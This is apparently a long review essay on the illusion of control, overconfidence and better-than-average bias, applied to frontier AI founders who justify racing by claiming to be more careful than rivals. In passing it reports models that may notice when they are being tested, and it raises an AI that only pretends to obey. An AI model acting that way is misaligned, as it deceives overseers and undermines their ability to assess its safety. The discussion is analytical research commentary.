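# Illusion of control and belief in one's own carefulness among builders of dangerous technology

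## The claim to be the more careful builder

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over an outcome. It is one of several related errors, studied by psychologists since the 1970s, in which people overrate their own powers, luck or virtue. It can do the most harm when people are handling something dangerous. The founders of several frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models of their time) may be an example. They have said publicly that their technology could end humanity, but they build it anyway, and a reason they often give is that others would otherwise build it less carefully.

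A builder's belief that they are more careful than others could be a sign of real caution. But nearly anyone in the same position might come to believe it, careful or not, and in that case an outsider learns very little from hearing it.

### Better us than them

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, made an early form of the argument in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would receive start-up pay. The email appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, part of Internal Tech Emails' archive of emails from public records.

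Altman wrote only that his own group would not be Google, not that it would be more careful. Then in June he sent Musk a plan for the lab that made safety a "first-class requirement", and Musk replied "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In the same email, Altman suggested that a public letter on regulation should wait until the lab had got going. On November 20 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI itself later published the November email during its dispute with Musk.

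Much of the distrust of Google focused on Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in December 2018 that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis"; both lines are in the archive of Internal Tech Emails. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged Musk's fear that Hassabis could use artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in every area, to set up a dictatorship. Sutskever shared the fear and concluded from it that OpenAI should not give Musk that kind of power either.

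A few years later, seven people left OpenAI in turn to found Anthropic. By their account in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on two convictions that held the group together. They believed that more computing power would keep making the models better with almost no end in sight, and that scale alone would not give the models the right values. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that the worst safety problems might appear only in very capable systems, so people who want to study those problems need such systems to work on. If no technique turned out to be good enough, Anthropic wrote, its job would be to collect the evidence for this and raise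 the alarm.

Musk had hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google, and after leaving he complained about what it had become (Fortune, 2023). He launched his own company, xAI, in July 2023. Hagy (2023) pointed out that Musk and Altman agreed on the danger and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that would stay on humanity's side. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and that June announced Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They promised to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

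By 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders, and the argument had gained a corollary. On September 29 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic afterwards commented that "you can't do safety from second place". This report has the remark second-hand, from *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), which summarises a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei replied to Calvin at length, conceding that Anthropic could have handled the episode better but defending the underlying idea, which he calls the "race to the top": a company that shows how to build the technology responsibly raises the bar for everyone, and it has far more influence if it is at the frontier. He had told the reporter of TIME's *Inside Anthropic* much the same in 2024. NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'*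 (2026) quotes him putting it more bluntly on the day of the accord: "Whoever wins AI, wins", and with cooperation "we can win safe".

Anthropic has since faced criticism itself. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a newly public company in a bitter split with the safety movement that had helped create it.

The claims in a chain like this can all be true. If OpenAI really was more careful than Google, and Anthropic more careful than OpenAI, then the founders of both were right and standards rose at each step. But if four founders each think their own company is the most careful of all, at least three are wrong, whatever their companies actually do. In public, the founders mostly stop short of claiming that. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2024 that the company was "trying to be the most responsible actors that we can be" (Quartz, *Anthropic's co-founders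 say their AI models are taking lessons*). Read strictly, this compares Anthropic with how responsible it could be, not with other companies.

### Four beliefs in one claim

A founder who says "better us than them" is committed to at least four beliefs, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The technology will come anyway.
2. We are more careful than our rivals.
3. Our care is enough to control the outcome.
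4. We will stay careful under pressure.

Altman started from the assumption in 2015 that AI was inevitable, and Musk was making the same assumption ten years later. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that it was happening with or without him, and that one could "either be a spectator or a participant". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark. Whether he was right depends on governments, investors and the supply of chips, and on how many people reason as he did, since each new entrant gives the next one better grounds for thinking that nobody can stop it. But this is a belief about the world, and a person could hold it without having a flattering opinion of himself. The rest of this section concerns the other three beliefs.

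The comparison with rivals is sharpest in a June 2026 Anthropic post on AI systems that help to build their successors. The company wrote that slowing down would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", everyone could be less safe. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson responds by asking why a runaway improvement in AI would be safer for having started at Anthropic. Anthropic assumes that it is not one of the least cautious actors, and so far AI companies have mostly assessed themselves. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk said the White House accord amounted to "grading each other's homework", which he thought, surely rightly, was better than each company assessing only itself.

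A company can be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If a third company enters with an independent risk of 5 per cent, the total rises to 1 − 0.9² × 0.95, or about 23 per cent, even though the newcomer is the most careful of the three.

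A careful entrant can avoid raising the total risk in two ways. It might take the place of a rival, which would lower the total to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. Or it might make its rivals safer, though it would have to bring each of them down from 10 per cent to about 7.7 just to return the total to its level before the entrant arrived. This is why the race to the top matters so much to Amodei's case. A careful entrant helps only if it influences what other companies do, and people can easily overrate their influence over others.

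The founders express little confidence about control in legal documents. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) highlights a passage in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus telling investors that the company tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that the company also conceded that its models may notice when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these statements should not be given too much weight. Still, the official position is that the care may not be enough, and the founders' confidence has to be inferred from their decision to go ahead.

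In September 2026, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, was asked why a worried company does not simply slow down. "We have multiple times in our history slowed down," he said in the interview, published as KNBA's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He did not say what the company had slowed, when, or for how long, and he added that no third party could validate what the companies were saying. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had softened the central commitment of its safety framework (its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them). According to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), its reason was that one company could not sustain a pledge when its rivals had made none. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow frontier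 AI development on its own.

### Errors that would produce the same beliefs

Psychologists have names for the errors that could lead a founder to believe in his own care, control and restraint on poor grounds.

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above their average peer on a valued trait. For example, usually well over half of the drivers in a group say they drive more safely than the average driver. Carefulness is a valued trait in people who build dangerous things, so the effect is directly relevant to builders' belief that they are more careful than their rivals.

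The illusion of control can lead builders to believe that their care is enough. A pedestrian has the same illusion when he keeps pressing the button at a crossing and feels that the light changes sooner because of it. Unrealistic optimism can lead to the same belief. It means judging bad events less likely for oneself than for comparable others, or than the base rate warrants, as when a smoker accepts that smoking causes lung cancer but expects his own lungs to be fine.

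"Overconfidence" is a looser word. Don Moore and Paul Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), found that researchers had been using it for three separate errors:

- Overestimation is thinking one's performance better than it is. A student expects 80 marks and gets 65.
- Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. An amateur runner expects to finish in the top ten and comes in fortieth.
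- Overprecision is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. A commuter is certain that the drive takes between 40 and 45 minutes, and over a year it does so about half the time.

The distinction matters because a person can make one of these errors without the others. After a hard exam, a student may overestimate her own mark and still believe, wrongly, that most of the class did better. So evidence that founders overestimate what their safety work achieves would not show that they also overplace themselves against rivals. Overplacement corresponds to founders' belief that they are more careful than their rivals, and overestimation to their beliefs that their care is enough and that it will last. Overprecision could affect any of these beliefs, since it concerns how sure a person is.

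The belief that we will stay careful is closer to restraint bias, the tendency to overestimate one's ability to resist a future temptation. A dieter shows this bias by buying a family-size bag of snacks and planning to eat only a handful. A company may show it too if it promises to hold back its best model but has not yet watched a rival release one.

### Who has made the connection to AI

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted a list of relevant biases in 2018 for a long research agenda on AI and human survival. Many findings in psychology had recently failed to replicate, and he tried to pick ones that had held up. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the passage because they feared computer scientists would not know the field. Critch published it only in 2024.

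Critch was concerned above all with systems that humanity could not stop once somebody had switched them on. He argued that a team might build such a system without recognising it, because without a developed science to guide them, developers would rely on intuition, which tends to make people feel in control. Optimism would add to the problem, because an AI disaster of this kind would kill the people who caused it, and people tend to expect misfortune to happen to others rather than to themselves. Developers might therefore think their own system safer than everyone else's, or expect it to hurt some people but never them. Critch added two less obvious sources of false comfort. Software teams tend to stay with a failing design once they have put work into it, and people grow fond of whatever they see every day.

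Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review a wider range of biases, about twenty in all. They cite research on financial trading which suggests that stress and competition strengthen the illusion of control, and infer that developers racing to release a product may be more prone to it than most people. They also discuss restraint bias, though chiefly in people who use AI tools and believe they will check the output. They looked for a remedy for this bias and found none. They are more guarded than Critch about optimism, because they found the literature too mixed, and the variation between individuals too great, to support general conclusions.

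Roy-Stang and Davies also propose an experiment in which participants would play a game with an AI partner that follows their instructions 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time, and would then rate how much control they had. Ratings well above the true figures would be evidence of illusory control over AI. They did not run the experiment, and they note that it could not account for an AI that only pretends to obey.

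In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern machine learning, wrote about why he had taken so long to worry about catastrophic risk when he had known the arguments for years. He attributed part of the delay to wanting to see his own work as good for the world. This is one man's recollection, so it proves little about others. But he had no commercial frontier lab to defend, and the desire he describes must be stronger in someone who has one.

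Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they treat any founder's confidence as a mistake that needs explaining. They offer several explanations in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Founders of bold companies overestimate their chances, because people who do so are more likely to found them. Whole fields can also get used to danger. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted a death rate about a hundred times today's because it compared well with the rest of medicine. People in AI have got used to a great deal of danger. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say bridge engineers aim for a less than 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge suffers serious structural failure over fifty years. They acknowledge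 that much of their psychology is guesswork.

None of these writers measured a bias in an AI developer. They argue by analogy from students, smokers and traders to a small group of founders, who could be less biased than those people or more. Founders know far more about their subject than a student in a laboratory knows about a coin toss, and they employ people who argue with them. But they are also more ambitious than the student, and stand to become far richer if they turn out to be right. Even if the analogy holds, a founder who really was careful would also believe that he was, so explaining how the belief could arise without carefulness does not show that it did.

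The founders can reasonably reply that people in denial do not talk about the danger as openly as they do. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and a smoker, argued that the link between cigarettes and cancer might not be causal. Altman, by contrast, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", a range too wide to be called overprecise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Some of them have also acted on the worry at a financial cost. Amodei held back the first version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the summer of 2022, and TIME reckoned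 that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars when OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such talk could win attention and funding in 2015, and that many of those who said the words never thought of the danger as something that would happen to their own friends and children. That is hard to check, and a simpler answer does not require anyone to be insincere. The smoker who imagines his lungs are healthy can accept that cigarettes kill and still think they will kill other smokers. A founder can likewise sincerely put the danger of AI at 25 per cent and believe that most of it lies in other people's laboratories. He has to see the danger before he can think of himself as the careful one.

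## Overestimating control over outcomes

A founder who believes that his company's care is enough is judging how much influence he has over events. Psychologists have studied such judgements for about fifty years, mostly in people who had no influence at all. In *The Illusion of Control*, the American psychologist Ellen Langer (1975) named the error and defined it as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds justify. She reported six experiments in which people seemed to make this error.

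### Langer's six experiments

Sociologists had already noticed that craps players act as though skill mattered, throwing the dice softly when they want a low number and hard when they want a high one. Langer suggested that people confuse chance with skill because the two often look alike. Games of skill usually involve an opponent, a choice, familiar materials and some personal involvement. She argued that when these features appear in a game of chance, they lead people to feel that they can influence the result.

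In the first experiment, participants cut cards against an opponent who behaved either confidently or nervously. Nobody can be good at cutting cards, but participants were more confident against the nervous opponent.

In *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, Clark and Wohl (2021) give the figures for the second experiment, which is the famous one. Office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Of those who took part, 27 chose their own card, and 26 received one from the experimenter that matched a card chosen by someone in the first group. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96.

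Langer then varied familiarity along with choice, and people were less willing to exchange tickets that carried familiar symbols. In the fourth experiment, some participants practised a new game of chance beforehand and others did not, and some played in person while others had someone play for them. She reported that practice and personal play both made people more confident, as she had predicted. She also expected that people who had longer to think about a lottery ticket would feel more involved and therefore more confident. She tested this by questioning people at a racetrack at different times before a lottery draw, and the prediction held.

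In the last experiment, participants received a three-digit lottery number either all at once or one digit a day for three days. Langer then offered everyone a ticket in another lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who got one digit a day, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those who got the whole number at once. Feeling involved seems to have led people to turn down a better chance of winning.

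A high asking price is weak evidence of a belief about odds, though. Someone may want $8.67 for a card because he likes the player on it, or because he would regret selling it if it won. Clark and Wohl add that people value things more once they own them. Only a direct question about the chance of winning can separate these motives from an illusion. Wohl and Enzle asked one in *The Deployment of Personal Luck*, and the participants who chose thought themselves both luckier and more likely to win. But the study had only 50 participants, and much larger studies have since found otherwise.

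### Judging control by success

In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published experiments in which people could have real control over a green light, and the researchers knew exactly how much. On each trial a student chose whether to press a button, then saw whether the light came on. Afterwards the student estimated how much control the button had given.

The true answer is the chance of the light coming on after a press, minus the chance of it coming on without one:

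ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on 75 per cent of the time after a press and 25 per cent of the time otherwise, ΔP is 0.5. If it comes on 75 per cent of the time whether or not the student presses, ΔP is zero and the button does nothing. A student who mostly notices the times he pressed and the light came on will have much the same experience in both cases.

Alloy and Abramson reported that students with symptoms of depression judged their control more accurately than other students, who tended to overestimate it. This became known as depressive realism, though several accounts, including Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*, question it. Cobbs ran similar tasks with clinically depressed patients and found them no more accurate than anyone else. All of his participants seemed to judge their control over a light by how often it came on, so they overestimated their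 control most when success was frequent and the button they pressed did little. In *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, Tang paid people for accuracy. The non-depressed students improved immediately after the payment but went back to overestimating on later tasks.

Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed in 1998 that people overestimate their control because they rely on a simple rule of thumb, the control heuristic. Under this heuristic, people feel in control of an outcome when they intended it and can see some connection between it and their action. The heuristic works well enough for a light switch but fails for a slot machine, where a player wants to win, pulls the lever and sometimes wins. It also explains why frequent success is so misleading, since intention, action and result occur together each time. People could correct the mistake by seeing what happens when they do nothing,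 but they tend to run few such trials and pay them little attention.

The order of successes may matter too. In 1975, Langer and Jane Roth asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everybody was right half the time. Those who had most of their successes early overestimated how well they had done and expected to do better in future. Forty per cent of all participants thought they would improve with practice. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts by Eben and colleagues in 2022 to repeat this. The first succeeded, though with a smaller effect than they had expected. The second had mixed results overall, but people with early wins again gave higher estimates of their ability to predict the coin. *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* reports some conflicting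 evidence from a related task, in which ratings of control were highest when success increased over time.

### Whether choice creates the illusion

For a long time, the evidence for the illusion looked strong. In 1996, Paul Presson and Victor Benassi published a first meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. Stefan and David (2013), in *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, pooled later experiments and found an average effect size (d) of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Assuming normal distributions, an effect size of 0.62 means that the average person exposed to one of the cues shows more of the illusion than about 73 per cent of those who were not.

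But Stefan and David also found that the studies varied greatly in what they measured, and suspected that they might not all be measuring the same phenomenon. An average over bets, resale prices and confidence ratings does not correspond to any single belief. The average can also be too high if researchers published the studies that found an effect but not the ones that didn't.

Failed replications had been accumulating for some time. Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec had struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice before it turned to studying real gamblers. In 1995 Anton Kühberger and colleagues reported four failed attempts to replicate the effect of choice. They also found no earlier replications of the football-card study in the literature on decisions, which they called "quite surprising" for such a well-known result. The statistician Andrew Gelman brought their paper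 to a wider audience in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports the most thorough test, a set of 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants in all. The researchers had expected to find a robust effect. In the first nine experiments, people either chose or were given lottery numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or identical-looking chocolates. They then rated their chances, placed bets or predicted how much they would enjoy the chocolate. Those who chose were no more optimistic than the others, with effect sizes from −0.16 to 0.15, none reliably different from zero.

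The questions might have been too crude to detect an illusion of control, so the researchers also ran a lottery in which choosing helped. Its six numbers had chances of winning from 10 to 60 per cent. Given 50 cents to bet with, people who could choose their number bet 25 cents on average, and those who couldn't choose bet 20. When all six numbers had the same 35 per cent chance, both groups bet 18 cents. Being able to choose raised bets only when it could improve the odds, so the bets showed no illusion of control.

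Klusowski and colleagues did find a small difference when they asked for exact probabilities. In one experiment, a computer hid a dollar in one of three boxes. People gave their box a 35.6 per cent chance of holding the money if they had picked it and 32.1 per cent if they had not. Most participants gave the right answer, so a minority accounted for the gap. In the last two experiments, the researchers therefore asked some people for estimates before anyone had a box. About a third of this group in one experiment and a quarter in the other already thought some boxes were more likely to hold the money, even though the researchers had told them the chances were equal. Such people choose the box they already favour when they can, and choosing it did not raise their estimate of its chances.

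Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the final experiment with 3,064 people. Of those who had chosen a box, 22.0 per cent gave uneven estimates, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who had been given one and 20.7 per cent of those who answered beforehand. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by 50 to 1 in the first comparison and 22 to 1 in the second. People who believed in fate, horoscopes and unlucky numbers were far more likely to give uneven estimates, as were gamblers with more severe gambling problems.

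Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but they wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues refuted something Langer never quite claimed. Lottery players pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. For Clark and Wohl, choice is one of several things that can strengthen an almost magical belief that there is more to the game than chance. This seems a fair account of lottery players, but it concedes much of Langer's theory, which treated choice as a cause of the false belief. In Clark and Wohl's account, choice is mostly a result of that belief.

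The evidence for familiarity is also weak. Chodzyńska and Polak (2020) based a study on Langer's third experiment and did not find that familiar tickets inspired more confidence. They did find some illusion of control, which weakened but did not disappear when they told people the exact odds, and they think Thompson's heuristic may explain it. Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition or personal involvement, and Monson and colleagues point out that their task took a few minutes and demanded almost no involvement. So the evidence that people misread a run of success as control is better than the evidence that choosing something makes them feel in control of it. Langer's other cues might still create the illusion, but nobody has tested them on nearly the same scale as choice.

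### Too high and too low

When people have no control over an outcome and cannot give a negative answer, any error in estimating their control is an overestimate, so an experimenter who averages their answers will find an illusion of control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argued that this had misled the whole field. In their account, people estimate their control badly but are not especially vain about it.

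Gino and colleagues tested how well people judge their control by giving them different amounts of it. *The illusion of the illusion of control*, by Collins, describes one of the experiments, in which participants clicked a mouse and had 0, 15, 85 or 100 per cent control over the result. People with little or no control overestimated it, while those with a great deal underestimated it, and the underestimation appeared in all three of the studies.

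One simple way to write down the idea is

estimate = r × actual control + (1 − r) × prior expectation

where r lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a person can learn from what he sees. Suppose that people come to a task expecting 50 per cent control and that r is 0.6. Someone with no control will estimate 20 per cent, and someone with complete control will estimate 80. Neither has any wish to feel powerful. Moore and Healy reason in the same way about overconfidence in general, which they trace to people's imperfect information about their own performance and their even poorer information about other people's.

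Harvard University concluded that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Some of her co-authors have since been recording who handled the data in the papers they wrote with her, and their Many Co-Authors project has a page for this one. Being listed there is not an accusation, but it makes independent evidence more valuable. In independent work, Cobbs also found that participants overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot.

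This undermines the usual lesson of the lottery experiments. Most people have considerable control over most of what they do in a day, and if Gino and colleagues are right, they probably underrate it. We therefore can't infer how a founder judges his control over a company from students who overestimate their control over a coin, because his judgment depends on how much control he has.

The same point applies to the experiment that Roy-Stang and Davies proposed, because their AI partner would obey its user at least 80 per cent of the time. Gino and colleagues would expect people with that much control to underestimate it. An experimenter who found this might conclude that people do not have illusions about controlling AI, even though the illusion would have appeared if the AI had obeyed only 10 or 20 per cent of the time.

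### Felt control and behaviour

In 1993 the British psychologist Frank McKenna reported that people thought an accident much less likely when they were driving than when they were passengers. They also thought themselves much less likely to drive into the car in front than to be hit from behind. People who simply believed they were lucky would expect to be safe as passengers too, so McKenna concluded that a feeling of control was responsible. Some of his drivers may have been right about themselves. But drivers as a whole cannot be much less likely to hit the car in front than to be hit from behind, because every such collision involves one driver who hits and one who is hit.

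In 1999, Mark Horswill and McKenna tested whether control changes the risks people take. They showed people videos of traffic and asked some to imagine driving and others to imagine being a passenger. Those who imagined driving preferred higher speeds. Since both groups watched the same roads, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, though the participants were in no danger of crashing. Davis and colleagues found in *Illusory personal control as a determinant of bet size and type* (2000) that craps players in real casinos bet more often, and bet more money, when they threw the dice themselves.

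Feeling in control can also reduce fear without reducing danger. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on an attack. Some had a dial that they believed would lower the dose. The dial did nothing, but these patients were less anxious and had fewer symptoms. The false belief helped them because the gas was only a test and their problem was the fear itself. A safety procedure that reassured engineers without making their system safer would also reduce fear, but in their case the fear might have been useful.

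In the study closest to a founder's situation, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues (2003) asked traders at investment banks in the City of London to watch a moving line on a screen, like a share price chart, and use three keys to push it as high as possible. They told the traders that the line moved partly at random and that the keys might have some effect, but the keys had none. The traders who thought they had done best scored lower at their jobs on analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less.

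The traders were experienced professionals in a competitive business, and their success was measured from their actual work. But the study found only a correlation between overestimating control and trading poorly. Overestimating control may make people worse traders, perhaps because they ignore warnings and take larger risks than they realise. Poor traders may also comfort themselves with a belief in their own influence, or a third trait, such as a weak grasp of randomness, may cause both. Because the study compares traders with one another, it cannot show how far the group as a whole overestimated its control of markets. It does count against the idea that success in a risky profession requires the illusion, since the traders who overestimated their control more tended to do worse.

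People may also act as if they believe in their control over an outcome when they merely like having it. In experiments on confidence, participants often choose between a bet on their own performance and a bet on a random draw. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* found that people prefer to bet on themselves even when they do not expect to do better that way. With one common method, this preference raised people's stated beliefs about themselves 18 per cent above their true beliefs and accounted for at least 68 per cent of their apparent overconfidence. Similarly, a founder who says that he would rather build the technology himself than leave it to a rival might just find it unbearable not to be in control.

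### A developer with partial control

An AI developer, unlike the buyer of a lottery ticket, has partial control over the outcome. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes how often it refuses them, and a skilled team can do this better than an unskilled one. Clark and Wohl make a similar point about poker players and stock traders, who overestimate their skill but are right that skill matters. Much of the developer's control is hard to observe, because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened. The three accounts of the illusion differ about what someone with this kind of control will believe.

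If Langer is right, an AI founder should feel more in control than he is, because he works on familiar material, is deeply involved in it and has competitors. He should also feel most confident when his competitors look weak. Langer's participants who cut cards against a nervous man had no better chance of winning, and a founder whose rivals seem clumsy about safety has no more control over his own models. However, this prediction relies on the cues that researchers have tested least since 1975. The founder's choice of his own safety strategy does not support it either, since the later experiments suggest he would have chosen that strategy because he already believed in it.

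On Thompson's account, the developer will judge his control by his successes. He intends the model to behave well, trains it to, and sees it behave well in test after test. He also needs to know how the model would have behaved without the training, which is the equivalent of not pressing the button. He can find this out for ordinary behaviour by testing a version of the model that has not had the training, but he cannot do so for catastrophes. A company that has released ten models without disaster is like someone who has pressed the button ten times, seen the light come on each time, and has no record of what happens when nobody presses it. If each release had carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the company would still have had about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of getting through all ten.

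Gino and colleagues' account could predict that developers overestimate or underestimate their control. Suppose a developer has 40 per cent of the control he would need, but his work on ordinary software has taught him to expect 80. If he can observe very little, so that r is 0.3, he will estimate 68 per cent. With much better evidence, at an r of 0.9, he would estimate 44. A pessimist who expected 10 per cent, with r again at 0.3, would underestimate his control at 19. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the disagreement depends on earlier beliefs, which people rely on when control is hard to observe. The founders' earlier beliefs could push their estimates up or down. Many have had careers in which talent and money solved difficult technical problems, but they have also said for years that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

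The accounts also suggest different remedies. If the error comes from poor information, better measurement should shrink it. If it comes from counting successes, more tests of the same kind will make it worse, and the developer needs comparisons instead. Tang's results with students suggest that simply asking people to be accurate may not help much for long.

Some theorists doubt that the illusion of control needs correcting. Gossner and Steiner (2018) show mathematically that when people cannot avoid misperceiving the world, the least harmful errors can be systematic, and they include an illusion of control among their examples. A person who wrongly thinks effort is useless may never find out what he could have done, which can be worse than wasting an afternoon on effort that doesn't help. This is a good argument for optimism in activities such as job hunting or learning the violin, where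 wasted effort does little harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought optimism about one's own abilities was often useful, but he made an exception for activities in which the margin for error is narrow and mistakes cause injury. He wrote that people do best in those activities with a highly accurate view of what they can do.

Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, distinguish whether skill affects the result of a task from whether a particular person has that skill. The word "control" tends to blur the two. A general knowledge quiz rewards knowledge, but a contestant who doesn't know the answers will still do badly. Developers are surely right that the safety of an advanced AI system depends on the skill of the people who build it, and in this respect the lottery is a poor model. But it may also be true that nobody, including them, has enough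 of that skill yet.

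## Rating oneself more careful and more ethical than others

Even if no AI company can yet control its most advanced systems, some companies must be more careful than others, and a founder who says "better us than them" thinks his company is one of the more careful ones. Psychologists have studied such beliefs in drivers, teachers, prisoners and many other groups. In nearly all these groups, most people rate themselves above their average peer, especially on honesty and other moral qualities. But this better-than-average effect is easy to misread, because most members of a group can sometimes have good reason to think they are above average.

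### Four ways of asking

Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, describe four ways in which researchers have measured the effect:

- In the direct method, people compare themselves with the average person on a single scale, for example from "much less honest" to "much more honest".
- In the indirect method, people rate themselves and the average person separately, and the researcher subtracts one rating from the other.
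- In the forced-choice method, people say only whether they are above or below average.
- In the percentile method, people estimate what percentage of others they outrank.

The percentile method shows error most clearly. People who give a percentile are comparing themselves with the median, the point that divides the top half of a group from the bottom half, and no more than half of the group can be above it. The other three methods usually involve comparison with an average, which most of a group can exceed. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, give the example of a test on which nine people score 50 and one scores 0. The average is 45, so nine of the ten score above it. Driving could be similar if a few reckless people cause most of the crashes.

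In the best-known percentile study, from 1981, the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 drivers in Sweden and the United States to place themselves in one of ten bands, from the least safe (or least skilled) tenth of their group to the most. Among the Swedes, 77 per cent put themselves in the safer half, as did 88 per cent of the Americans. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers, who compared themselves with others in their state. On a scale like Svenson's, 93 per cent said they were safer than the median driver and 91 per cent said they were more skilled. That scale has no band for "exactly average", so Koppel and colleagues gave some drivers a version with a midpoint. On that version, the figure fell to 78 per cent for skill but only to 91 per cent for safety.

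Zell and colleagues pooled 124 articles with 965,307 participants and found an average effect size of 0.78 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84) for people's tendency to rate themselves above average. If ratings followed a bell curve, this would mean that about 78 per cent of people rated themselves above the "average" point. Five samples supply more than 900,000 of the participants, but the estimate hardly depends on them, and it is the same for students and non-students.

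The percentile method shows error in self-ratings most clearly, but it produced the smallest effect, 0.62 compared with 0.91 for the direct method. Zell and colleagues also estimated how large the effect would be if journals had strongly favoured results that showed it, and on their harshest assumption the percentile figure dropped to 0.21.

The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), and the harshest assumption reduced the abilities figure almost to zero. A founder who calls his company careful is describing mostly its character and partly its ability, so the larger figure is probably more relevant.

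### Ethics among researchers

Scientists resemble AI developers more than drivers do, and thousands of them have rated their own conduct in a survey. In the autumn of 2022, the government agency Statistics Sweden invited 33,290 researchers and doctoral students employed at the country's state-funded universities to take part, and 11,050 answered. They read eight rules of good research practice from the Swedish Research Council, including telling the truth about one's research, being open about commercial interests, and trying not to harm people, animals or the environment. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they followed good practice compared with other researchers in their field.

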